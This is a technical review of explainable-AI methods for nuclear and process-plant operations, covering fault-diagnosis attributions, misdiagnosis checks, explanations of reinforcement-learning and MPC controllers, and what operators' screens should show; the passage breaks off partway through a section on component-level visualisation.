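When something goes wrong in a nuclear plant, operators identify the event and follow the written procedure for it. Several Korean groups have built networks to help identify events. *Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reviews some of this work. In one system from 2022, a recurrent network and a set of decision trees detect anomalies, and SHAP shows which sensors contributed most. Another project, on equipment wear, turns SHAP charts into sentences for people who don't work with machine learning.

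Koo, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Abnormal State Diagnosis and Operator-centered Explanation Using XAI-based Deep Learning*, wanted explanations that refer to the variables in the operators' procedures. They simulated 12 abnormal events in 382 runs and used 41 variables from the procedures. A conventional network that received all 41 variables had an accuracy of 0.942, but for one event its Grad-CAM map highlighted two variables that aren't in that event's procedure. Their own system has 12 smaller networks, each of which receives only the variables from one procedure, and a further model that combines their outputs. The system's accuracy was 0.944. When it diagnoses an event, the operator sees the Grad-CAM map from that event's network.

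The new maps fit the procedure whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, because the network behind each map receives only the variables from that procedure. The map also covers just one of the 12 networks whose outputs went into the diagnosis. If the other 11 outweighed it, the operator would see an explanation of an output that favoured a different event. The conventional network's odd map may have been more informative, at least for an engineer, because it gave reason to ask why the network had used those two variables. Koo and colleagues' design does make the display easier to use alongside the procedure, apparently without reducing accuracy.

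### Using the explanation to check the diagnosis

An operator may not have time during an event to study a list of attribution scores. Shin and Lee (2024), in *Ensuring Trustable Results through Misdiagnosis Detection with Explainable AI*, think raw attributions might even confuse operators, because the attributions can differ from the operators' own understanding of the event. Shin and Lee pass the attributions to a second model, which predicts whether the diagnosis can be trusted.

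*VODCA* (Oh and Jeong, 2020) had done something similar for machinery a few years earlier. It trained a convolutional network to detect faults and computed a class activation map, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, for each decision. It then trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress and rebuild only the maps from correct decisions. Two statistical charts track the compressed version of each new map, and the system raises an alarm when both go outside their limits. The method assumes that a map from a wrong decision looks unlike the maps from correct ones.

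They tested this on two public sets of engine data, one with little noise and one with noisy test data. On the first set, the network made 67 errors, and the check caught 65 of them with 5 false alarms. On the second, the check caught 109 of 117 errors with 19 false alarms. Going by the reported accuracies, the test sets had roughly 1,300 and 810 samples, so the check wrongly flagged about 0.4 and 2.7 percent of the correct decisions. These results are much better than those of most monitors in the previous section, but the task was much easier, with only two possible answers.

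Oh and Jeong report that accuracy rose from 94.9 to 99.5 percent on the first set and from 85.6 to 96.7 percent on the second. These figures count each error that the check caught as a correct result. This is reasonable with two classes, because if "faulty" is wrong then "normal" must be right. In a plant with 15 possible faults, an operator who learns that the diagnosis is wrong still has 14 other faults to consider. Results were less impressive in a trial on a machine that grinds sapphire nozzles, where accuracy rose from 78.4 to 87.2 percent.

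Shin and Lee worked with 15 abnormal events in a simulated pressurised water reactor with 391 monitored parameters. A convolutional network diagnosed the event, and LRP scored every parameter. They assumed that the scores for a given event form a similar pattern when the diagnosis is right, but not when it is wrong. A second model, a set of decision trees, learned the usual pattern for each event. It also needed examples of bad patterns, so they computed the scores for the network's second choice in each case and labelled those as wrong.

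The network was trained on data with at most 1 percent noise and tested on data with 5 percent noise. It identified the right event in 85.76 percent of test samples. The second model flagged 88.06 percent of the wrong diagnoses and 3.15 percent of the right ones. If the test set was the same size as the training set, as the figures imply, the approximate counts were as follows.

| | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
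|---|---|---|
| Flagged as untrustworthy | 1,090 | 5,068 |
| Not flagged | 33,580 | 687 |

About 82 percent of the flagged diagnoses were wrong, compared with 2 percent of the unflagged ones and 14 percent overall. Flags this accurate could be very useful to an operator. But if the network were wrong in only 1 percent of cases and the flagging method had the same error rates, only about 22 percent of the flagged diagnoses would be wrong. The samples are also far from independent. Each simulated run supplied 55 of them, so the 5,755 wrong diagnoses could have come from as few as 105 runs.

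It's not clear how much the explanation adds here. A network like this already gives each event a probability, and a low probability is itself a warning. Relevance scores roughly add up to the output they explain, so unless the researchers rescaled them, the second model could have inferred the network's confidence from their total. Shin and Lee don't compare their flags with a simple threshold on the network's probability, so their result shows that the second model can catch errors but not that it needs the pattern of relevance to do so.

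Shin, Bae and Lee (2025) later reported in a journal paper, *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI*, that the method identified about 80 percent of misdiagnosed cases, and they call it an independent verification mechanism. It is independent only in a weak sense, because the scores come from the same network and sensors as the diagnosis, so a drifting sensor could distort both. The 2024 test also covered only the 15 events that the network could diagnose. The network would always misdiagnose any other event, and operators would particularly need a warning in that case.

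In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee describe the flag as "trustworthiness information" for operators, who make the final decision and must be able to judge for themselves when the model is wrong. For that purpose, it would make sense to show operators the flag first and let them open the scores behind it.

### Randomising the network

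Engineers can also damage a network on purpose to test whether the scores depend on what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back. An attribution that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal as the weights are replaced. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the labels, and compared the attributions with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

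Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its combination with Grad-CAM, which some nuclear diagnosis research has used, hardly changed either.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. With several layers randomised, the pictures still looked much the same, and the ranking of inputs by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when the ranking also took the sign of the scores into account, its similarity to the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the first layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues explain that these methods multiply by the input, whose pattern then dominates the picture.

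In state C the deviations are −4 for temperature, 0 for feed and 3 for pressure. Gradient times input gives the feed a score of zero whatever the weights are, so only temperature and pressure can be highlighted, even in a network that has learned nothing. Checking that the highlighted variables are the ones that moved away from normal is therefore a weak test of the explanation, yet both Agarwal and colleagues and Gravanis and colleagues rely on it. The sign of a score carries more information about the network than its size does, which is a reason not to colour a display by size alone.

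Later work qualified the 2018 results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights, although the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the task. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, and one network was trained to recognise the first object and another to recognise the second. Both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, so guided backpropagation passed after all.

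The two-object design would suit a plant simulator well. Engineers could simulate faults in the reactor and the separator together, train one network to diagnose only the reactor and another to diagnose only the separator, and see whether they can tell the two networks apart from the attributions. Gravanis and colleagues, Koo and colleagues, and Shin and Lee don't report a test of either kind.

### When attributions disagree

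Lee and colleagues warn that explanations computed after training may not reflect a network's internal workings, and they recommend comparing several explanation methods with each other and with the physics of the plant. The comparison with physics is useful for finding errors in a diagnosis, but it can't show that an explanation is faithful. A network can reach a diagnosis in a way that makes no physical sense, and a faithful explanation should then look physically wrong.

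Comparing methods is not a conclusive check either, because two methods can disagree when both are correct. In state D, gradient times input gives the feed a score of 0 because it measures against a normal reading, while SHAP gives it −0.8 because it measures against an average over all the training data. Two methods can also agree because they share a weakness, such as multiplying by the deviation.

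*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that even a correct score may not answer the operator's question. The paper covers methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that are both complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. In a linear method, the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For example, a diagnosis might depend on one temperature, with a fault score of 0 at the baseline and 2 at the present reading. Any complete method must give the temperature a score of 2. But between those two temperatures, the fault score could rise steadily to 2, or it could climb to 3 and then fall to 2. A slightly higher temperature would make the fault more likely in the first case and less likely in the second, and an operator couldn't tell which from the attribution, because it is the same in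 both. The paper proves that such models exist for any attribution, so a conclusion about local behaviour drawn from the attribution alone can be no better than a guess.

Trained networks may be smoother than the models in the proof, so the scores could still be a fair guide in practice. An easy alternative is to change a reading and run the network again, which could help settle the disagreement over fault 8. If resetting the compressor reading to normal leaves the diagnosis at fault 8, but resetting the reactor's cooling-water temperature changes it, integrated gradients was more accurate in that case.

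### Sensors that measure the same thing

Changing one reading at a time is also difficult because plant measurements move together. If three thermometers sit on the same tray of a column and a program resets one reading to normal, the network receives a combination that never occurs in a healthy plant, and its output may be uninformative. SHAP constantly creates such combinations when it fills in typical values for missing inputs.

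Duplicate sensors also make the ranking of inputs partly a matter of chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable when engineers retrain it, and complete (which here, unlike above, means that it puts every input in order). The reason is that if two thermometers carry the same information, training may produce a network that relies more on the first or an equally accurate one that relies more on the second. A stable and complete ranking must put the same thermometer ahead for both networks, so it is wrong about one of them.

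In their survey of 77 public datasets, retraining a model with a different random seed changed the ranking of inputs in 68 percent of the datasets. When two inputs are interchangeable, their order can flip half the time. Most of their evidence concerns decision trees and the average importance of an input over many cases, so the rate for a single diagnosis by a neural network could be higher or lower. The proof doesn't depend on the type of model, and they name repeated measurements of one physical quantity as a typical source of the problem.

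Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP scores, which reduces the flips to under 1 percent and shows interchangeable inputs as ties. This would help an engineer who wants to know which measurements matter for a type of fault. It would also keep the pattern operators associate with a fault from changing whenever somebody retrains the network. But the average describes 25 networks, and the operator is questioning a diagnosis from one of them. If that network relied on a single thermometer that has drifted, the average would divide the importance among all three thermometers and hide the network's reliance on that one. The network's own scores would identify the thermometer it used, and comparing that thermometer with the other two would show whether its reading was wrong.

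## How can a control action be explained?

A control move is harder to check than a diagnosis, partly because several commands may be equally good. A slightly cold column might recover just as well with two points more steam now or one point more for twice as long. The better choice depends on the price of steam and how close the product is to its quality limit.

Each command changes the network's next input. Suppose the network opens the valve too far, the column overheats, and the next command closes the valve. An operator who asks about the second command may learn that closing the valve was the right response to a hot column, but not that the first command caused the overheating.

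### Policy, reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the rule that turns the state of the plant into an action. In a neural controller, the network is the policy. The reward is a score for each step, and the value of an action is the total reward expected to follow from it:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right]$$

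Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ the action, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\pi$ the policy that makes all later decisions. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to control four connected water tanks in simulation, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a decision every 20 seconds, so a reward seven minutes away counts for about 11 percent of an immediate one. These settings suit water tanks, but a controller using them would practically ignore the effects of its actions on a column that takes an hour to respond.

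The reward has to combine everything the plant's owners want into one number. For heating and cooling in buildings, that number is typically a weighted sum of energy cost and discomfort. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) points out that training maximises the reward exactly as written. Anything missing from the formula has no influence on the policy unless engineers enforce it separately as a hard limit.

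A study of compressed air shows how easily a term can go missing. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, simulated three compressors that supply a tool factory. Their reward is the negative sum of the energy cost, a penalty for switching compressors too often, and a pressure penalty:

$$P_{\text{pressure}} = \alpha\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_{\text{actual}}}{p_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)$$

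As printed, the reward applies this penalty only above the reference pressure and has no penalty for low pressure, so the best policy would be to leave the compressors off. The trained network doesn't do this, so the training presumably included something the formula leaves out. An experienced operator could probably have spotted the gap from the formula without knowing about neural networks.

### Probing the policy with chosen states

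Bezold and colleagues explained their controller in three steps, the first of which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. They held the pressure at one of five levels between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, and plotted the network's command. The command rose smoothly with demand when there was one compressor, but with three it jumped at certain points, much as a conventional controller starts another machine when demand passes a threshold.

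This kind of policy probing reveals the fault that attribution missed in state D of the toy controller, where the feed has collapsed but the network still adds steam. If an engineer starts from an ordinary cold column and lowers the feed step by step, the command stays at +2 percent, which shows that the network ignores a falling feed. A process engineer would recognise this as dangerous and could find it before the controller ran the plant.

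Probing shows the effect of lowering the feed only if somebody thinks to test it. A computer can easily draw one curve for each of 30 inputs, but there are 435 pairs of inputs, and some faults appear only when three or four readings change together. Probing is even harder when a network has memory. The compressed-air network is partly recurrent, so its command may depend on the last few minutes as well as on the present readings. The probes set the pressure, the forecast and the compressor levels but not the contents of this memory, so two operators who saw the same readings could get different commands, and the curves would not explain why.

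### Sensitivities, SHAP and saliency maps

The second step averaged the size of the gradient over 800 random states, and the third computed SHAP scores. Both ranked pressure first in every set-up and usually ranked the demand a few seconds ahead second. With three compressors and a three-step forecast, they scored the level of one compressor differently. Relative to pressure, SHAP gave that level 0.28 and the nearest forecast 0.27, while the gradients gave them 0.08 and 0.32.

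These averages help an engineer check the design, but the scores for single cases are more relevant to an operator. At minimum pressure with no demand expected, the pressure contributed +5.55 to the command and the forecast −5.24. With the smaller contributions from the compressor levels, the total was −0.34. As in state C of the toy controller, the command is small because two large contributions mostly cancel, so a modest error in the forecast could change it considerably.

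Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP scores after only five rounds of training, and a compressor level scored highest instead of pressure. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a network has learned a reasonable policy. But a barely trained network may actually respond mostly to an irrelevant input, and an operator would want to know if a controller in use did the same.

The study reports energy savings of about 4 percent compared with the factory's installed controller, mainly because the network kept the pressure lower. This figure comes from a calculation on recorded data for one representative day, not from a trial in the factory. The network received the demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds, depending on the set-up. If these were recorded values rather than forecasts, as the description suggests, the saving would probably be smaller in practice. The study didn't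 test whether the explanations helped anyone run the compressors.

Claims about what a policy has learned need their own test. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined saliency maps, which show attributions as a heatmap over an image, for networks that play video games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The heatmap was bright around the tunnel, which fits the popular explanation that the network has learned to aim at tunnels. The researchers tested this explanation by mirroring the bricks, which moved the tunnel to the other side. The bright area did not follow the tunnel, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

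Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about the behaviour of such networks from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims explained what the network had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. They recommend using the maps to find hypotheses and then testing each one by changing the game.

The same approach would work in a plant simulator. "The network anticipates demand" is the same kind of claim as "the network aims at tunnels", and engineers could test it by moving a demand peak ten minutes later and checking whether the compressors also start ten minutes later. They should change the simulated plant rather than just one reading, because plant measurements change together.

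### Splitting the expected reward

Attribution traces a command back to its inputs. An operator may be more interested in what the command is for, and the reward contains that information. If the reward is a sum of parts, the value is a sum of the same parts:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_k Q^{\pi}_k(s,a)$$

Each $Q_k$ is the expected total of one part, such as energy or product quality. Engineers can train a separate value estimate for each part or, as Kim and colleagues did, run a simulator forward and add up each part. Here are made-up values for a distillation column where the network would increase the steam and the operator would rather leave the valve alone.

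| Move | Energy | Off-spec product | Safety margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network: open by 2 points | −3.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Operator: leave as it is | −2.0 | −5.0 | −0.2 | −7.2 |

The network's move uses more energy and slightly reduces the safety margin, but it avoids a large loss of product. Seeing this trade-off lets the operator disagree with a specific part of it. For example, off-spec product matters less if today's product is going to a customer with looser requirements. If the weight given to off-spec product falls below about a third of its original value, leaving the valve alone becomes the better move. The network cannot account for the customer's requirements unless its inputs include them.

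The reward can also be split by time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) calculates when the network's policy can be expected to earn each part of the reward. In the four-tank system, Kim and colleagues found that the network first reduced the level error in one tank and only later in both. An operator who knew this would be less likely to intervene while the second tank's level was still wrong.

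A split can show only the factors that have their own part in the reward. If the compressed-air controller really had been trained on the printed formula, its table would have columns for energy, high pressure and switching, but nothing to show that low pressure was about to stop the factory's tools.

### Showing what would happen next

Operators don't think in units of reward, so it may be better to show them the predicted temperatures, levels and flows. Kim and colleagues' system can show these for the network's own commands and for an alternative the user asks about, such as running pump 1 at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds. A simulator runs both versions, returns control to the network after the 200 seconds in the alternative, and plots the results together.

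Kim and colleagues' most useful example involves an inverse response, in which a level first moves away from its new set point before coming back. An operator could easily think the controller had failed. Kim and colleagues asked for the opposite pump commands over that period. The first tank's level no longer moved the wrong way, but the second tank's inverse response grew, and control became worse overall. A chart with both versions shows why the strange move was reasonable, which the command and its attribution scores would not show.

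The system also accepts vague requests. A "more conservative" controller with a smoothing factor of 0.3, for example, moves each command only 30 percent of the way from the previous command to the one the network chose. A user can also ask for a simple on-off controller, and a language model writes the code for it. With its best model and a few worked examples, the system matched 97.5 percent of 90 test questions to the right type of explanation. The researchers generated those questions themselves and judged the quality of the explanations without a user study, so the figure doesn't show that an operator would understand the answers.

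All of this depends on the simulator, so the move and the prediction can both be wrong for the same reason, as with the forecast at Kawasaki. If the simulated column responds to steam faster than the real one, a network trained on it will learn to stop adding steam too early, and the predicted trajectory will show that this works. Comparing past predictions with what the plant did would reveal such an error, at least for moves the plant has made. The operator's rejected alternative is never tried, so its prediction is harder to check.

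### Counterfactual explanations

The pump example is a counterfactual about actions, because it changes the command and follows the consequences. A counterfactual can also be about the plant's state, giving the nearest state in which the network would have decided differently. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactuals to reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Kim and colleagues' work is an exception if counterfactuals about actions count.

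In state A of the toy controller, the column is one standard deviation too cold and the network adds two points of steam. The smallest change that brings the command to zero is raising both temperature and pressure by half a standard deviation. This is mathematically right but not very helpful, because nobody would think of a small rise in pressure as an answer to "why more steam?" A simpler counterfactual, "if the temperature were normal, the valve would not move", requires a larger change but is much easier to use. Both statements are the same in state D, and neither mentions the missing feed.

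Valve commands are also difficult to explain because they change continuously, whereas a diagnosis changes from one fault to another at a definite boundary. Someone therefore has to decide how large a change in a command counts as a different decision. A one-point reduction in steam might be trivial in one column and important in another.

Bhakte and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Counterfactual Explanations to Support Digitalized Plant Operations*, show both the appeal of counterfactuals and a risk. Their network diagnoses faults in a simulated reactor but doesn't control it. For each diagnosis, the display shows the nearest past samples from the most likely classes, which avoids impossible combinations of readings. At one point in a run where the coolant was getting colder, the network gave a probability of 0.42 to a wrong fault, 0.34 to the right one and 0.24 to normal operation.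 The counterfactual for "normal" had the coolant at 345.20 °C and the reactor at 402.10 °C, values that Bhakte and Srinivasan present as targets for the operator.

The advice makes sense here because the coolant really was too cold. But a counterfactual for a diagnosis gives the readings that would make the network output "normal", and reaching those readings may not be right for the plant. If a thermometer had drifted instead, an operator following the same targets would heat a reactor that was working normally.

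*Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (Deshmukh, Srivatsan and colleagues, 2023) finds the smallest change to the policy itself that would raise or lower its total reward to a chosen level. An engineer could use this method to see which behaviours separate a mediocre controller from a better one. It is less suitable for an operator judging a single valve move.

### Turning the network into rules

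Policy distillation replaces the network with a model people can read, usually a decision tree. Engineers run the network on many plant states, record its commands, and fit a tree that predicts them. Operators can then follow a chain of if-then rules from the current readings to a command. Fidelity is how closely the tree's commands match the network's, and the usual measure for a continuous command is the $R^2$ score already used for probes.

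The loss is easy to calculate for the toy controller. Suppose the tree tests whether the temperature is more than 0.71 standard deviations below normal, whether the feed is more than 0.71 above, and whether the pressure is more than 0.71 above. These thresholds are about the best possible for a tree with one test per input. The tree has eight outcomes, and its command for each is the network's average command over the matching training states. Its fidelity is 0.74.

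| State | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| A: slightly cold | +2.0% | +2.6% |
| B: extra feed | +2.0% | +2.6% |
| C: very cold, high pressure | +2.0% | +0.2% |
| D: slightly cold, feed collapsed | +2.0% | +2.6% |

The tree works fairly well in A and B. In C it is almost useless, because it treats "very cold" like "cold" and the two effects cancel completely. This failure barely affects the average of 0.74, since states like C rarely occur in training. A larger tree would fit better, but a tree with hundreds of outcomes is no easier to read than a network. Bezold and colleagues similarly say that trees and rule tables may be reliable only where training data are dense.

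The tree's score on recorded states also doesn't show how well it would run the plant. A slightly different command changes the plant's next state, and after an hour the tree may face conditions that the network never produced. VIPER, a 2018 method for extracting decision trees, addresses this by running the tree in simulation, computing the network's action in each state that results, and refitting the tree. It also gives more weight to states in which a wrong action does more harm.

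If the tree performs nearly as well as the network, engineers may prefer to install the tree as the controller. The rules on the screen then control the valve directly, so the tree's fidelity to the network no longer matters. The tree may still be wrong, and this one still adds steam in state D, but anyone who reads its rules can see that none of them covers low feed.

### Operators who switch off a working controller

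Operators may not understand a controller even when exactly how it works is known. Model predictive control (MPC) has an explicit model, score and set of limits, yet operators sometimes mistake a working MPC program for a faulty one and switch it off. Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, give the example of an operator who runs the upstream part of a process while the program makes moves to help the downstream part. Nothing in the upstream part seems to call for these moves. Switching to manual control then raises operating costs and the operator's workload.

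Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2002. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) describes the design of a decision-support system for model predictive control (MPC) operators, whose displays relied on tables of numbers. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2021) presents interactive charts for diagnosing odd behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* (Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) applies attribution directly to the MPC program instead of first training a network to imitate it, because the imitation could lose important information.

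Attribution is weak at explaining actions taken to prevent a future problem. Suppose a greenhouse is at 22 °C with a limit of 25 °C, and the program starts cooling because sunshine would otherwise bring it to 28 °C. The current temperature doesn't explain the cooling. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) looks for the future limit that made the action necessary.

They start with a by-product of the optimisation called a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) multiplier. There is one for each limit, and it measures how much the best achievable cost would improve if that limit were slightly looser:

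$$\lambda_i = \frac{\partial J^*}{\partial c_i}$$

Here $J^*$ is the lowest achievable cost and $c_i$ is the limit, with the sign chosen so that $\lambda_i$ is never negative. A multiplier of zero normally means that the limit isn't affecting the plan. The method removes the limit with the largest multiplier and solves the problem again. If the first move changes and the new plan breaks that limit, the limit was a reason for the move. The method adds evidence from a map of cause and effect in the process and from time-lagged patterns in historical data. A language model then combines the test result and this evidence into a paragraph.

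The paper's main result is an explanation accuracy of 0.478, compared with 0.311 for LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model around the current input. An automatic scoring program called RAGAS rated each explanation from 0 to 1 for similarity of meaning and overlap of facts with a reference answer written by people, so 0.478 doesn't mean that 47.8 percent of the explanations were right. Both figures come only from the greenhouse, although the abstract presents them as covering three applications.

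| Application | LIME | Causal abduction, shared settings | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 0.311 | 0.478 | – |
| Building heating and cooling | 0.225 | 0.394 | 0.894 |
| Tennessee Eastman process | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.880 |

Calibration means adjusting the size at which a multiplier counts as important, using part of the data from each application. The greenhouse has no calibrated score because its comfort limits are penalties in the cost function and have no multipliers. The jump to 0.88 warrants caution because, elsewhere in the paper, using greenhouse settings for the building lowers accuracy by only 0 to 1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.394 to 0.894. On the Tennessee Eastman process, the uncalibrated method scored slightly better without its historical patterns, at 0.415.

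Seven experts also rated the explanations. Four were control engineers, two were psychologists and one was a mathematician; none is described as a plant operator. On a scale of 1 to 5, their ratings averaged 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness, and they agreed little with one another. When asked which explanation would better support their decisions in a live control room, they chose causal abduction over LIME 62 percent of the time.

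One of the paper's examples explains an early-morning heating command as preventing the greenhouse from breaking a "minimum safety constraint" of 18 °C. But the paper's description of the greenhouse sets the safety limit at 14 °C, and 18 °C is only the lower end of the comfort range. An operator who wanted to save energy by letting the temperature drop to 17.5 °C would wrongly be told that this was unsafe. The method also gives each explanation a confidence score, but the score is fixed for each type of reason, so it doesn't reflect how certain a particular explanation is. For example, safety explanations confirmed by a multiplier and a second solution always get 0.95.

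The central test, removing a limit and solving again, still gives better evidence of what caused a move than an attribution score does. A neural controller has no list of limits to remove, and Naagarajan and colleagues leave such controllers for future work. If engineers trained the network to imitate an MPC program, they could run that program alongside it. When both produce the same move, the explanation of the program's move would at least show that the move is defensible, although the network may have computed it differently.

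### What the hidden layers add

Most of these methods don't need the hidden layers. Probing the policy requires only its inputs and outputs, and the trajectories and reward splits require a simulator or a value estimate.

Researchers in this area first used hidden layers to draw maps. In 2016, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor applied t-SNE to the activations of networks that play Atari games and found groups of game states that matched recognisable stages of play. A similar map of a plant controller might show that it treats start-up, normal running and a change of feed as three separate situations. If a start-up state appeared among the normal ones, an engineer could investigate why, but the map wouldn't show whether the controller's next action was good.

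Plans are more promising. Jenner and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on a chess network's activations. In positions with a single clear best line, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. Bush and colleagues (2025) found plans in a network that solves Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. When they altered the activations that encoded a plan, the network's behaviour changed accordingly, so it was using the plan.

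A small plant controller may not contain a plan, because it can learn a good response to each state without representing what comes next. Even if it does contain one, running the controller in a simulator is an easier way to see its future actions. Reading the hidden layer would be useful if it encoded a prediction that differed from the simulator's. For example, if a well-tested probe decoded a prediction of 85 °C in ten minutes while the simulator predicted 92 °C, at least one would be wrong, and the operator could watch the temperature to find out which.

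The value estimate comes closest to measuring decision quality, because it is the only signal from inside a learned controller that bears directly on whether a better action was available. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Engineers usually discard the critic after training. If they kept it, the operator's screen could show the estimated value of the network's action beside that of the operator's preferred action.

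The critic's estimate tends to be too high for the move the network chooses. Suppose five moves are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The controller picks the move with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 1.16 too high and the other four are 0.29 too low, so the chosen move looks 1.45 better than the operator's equally good alternative. The bias grows with the number of moves to choose from.

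Researchers have known about this overestimation since the 1990s. A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate, as in soft actor-critic, the method behind Kim and colleagues' network. This reduces the bias but can make the estimates too low. For a display, engineers could also train a new critic after the policy is final, on data not used to choose that policy. The policy would then not have been trained to favor actions that the new critic overestimates.

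The critic's estimate for the operator's alternative is mostly a guess unless engineers try such moves in a simulator. A critic learns from moves that have been tried, and a controller that always adjusts the valve when the column is cold provides no data on what happens when the valve is left alone. The critic's scores also leave out whatever the reward leaves out, so a move that saves energy by letting the pressure fall could get an excellent score if the reward doesn't account for pressure.

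Engineers can check the critic's estimates for moves actually made at the plant. If the critic predicted a total reward of −4.5 over the next hour and the actual total was −9, either a disturbance occurred or the estimate was wrong. One case isn't enough to tell which, but a critic that overestimates the reward week after week in the same conditions isn't reliable enough to show to an operator deciding whether to override a valve.

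## What should the operator's screen show?

A critic's estimate or a probe reading, even a correct one, is useless if the operator can't find it in time or doesn't know what to do about it. The screen's design therefore has to start from the operator's task.

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) takes this approach to abnormal situations. It uses four steps from a method the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed for analysing human error: operators detect that something is wrong, assess the plant's condition, plan a response and act on it. For each step, the paper lists possible errors and information that might prevent them.

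| Step | Possible error | Information that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Missing an important alarm or trusting a faulty sensor | Checks on the sensor signals; whether the plant meets the conditions for starting a procedure |
| Assess | Mistaking the cause | The diagnosis and the reasons for it |
| Plan | Misjudging the time available | Time left before an automatic shutdown; forecasts of key variables |
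| Act | Skipping a step or operating the wrong equipment | Guidance through the procedure |

Information from hidden layers mostly belongs in the assessment step, where the operator works out what is happening and whether the network's output makes sense. In closed-loop control, the controller's action may be part of the problem, so the operator also needs to know what the controller is doing and how to take over from it.

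### Time to read an explanation

Reading an explanation takes up part of the time an operator has to respond. Suppose a plant will shut down automatically in 12 minutes. If the operator needs one minute to notice the problem and two to carry out the response, and the process takes five to react, four minutes remain for assessing and planning. A chart of attribution scores that takes five minutes to check is too slow, even if every score is right.

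Assessors using a staffing method from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2001) compare the longest time an operator may be away from the control room with the shortest time in which a situation could become unrecoverable. Designers could compare the time it takes to read a display with that same shortest time. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a guide to alarms from the consultancy exida, puts operators' chance of responding successfully to a dangerous situation at 90 percent, but only if they have clear indications, suitable training and more than 20 minutes, and someone is always watching the process.

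Some emergencies leave operators much less time. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody can study a neural network's reasoning at that pace. Operators are more likely to have time for explanations when a problem develops slowly, such as a heat exchanger gradually fouling, or when a first warning arrives well before the alarms.

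### Showing components instead of sensors

One way to save time is to show operators parts of the plant instead of a long list of sensor scores. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, do this for a nuclear diagnosis network like the one in Shin and Lee's misdiagnosis study. They arrange readings in a grid that follows the plant's layout, so readings from the same system are grouped together. They score the readings with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps only positive contributions, so the operator never sees evidence against the diagnosis.

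The raw scores can highlight parts of the plant that seem unrelated to the event. Shin and colleagues filter them with multilevel flow modelling (MFM), a method that describes what the parts of a plant do, such as storing water or transporting heat, and how a change in one function affects the others. For each event, they set one or two functions in the model to "high" or "low". For example, they represent a leak in the line that draws water out of the reactor coolant system as low water transport to that line's heat exchanger. Software then traces the consequences from function to function, producing a tree of possible paths, or branches.

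When the network diagnoses an event, the program takes that event's tree and chooses one branch:

$$B^* = \arg\max_{B}\ \sum_{c\in B}\ \max_{p\in c} R_p$$

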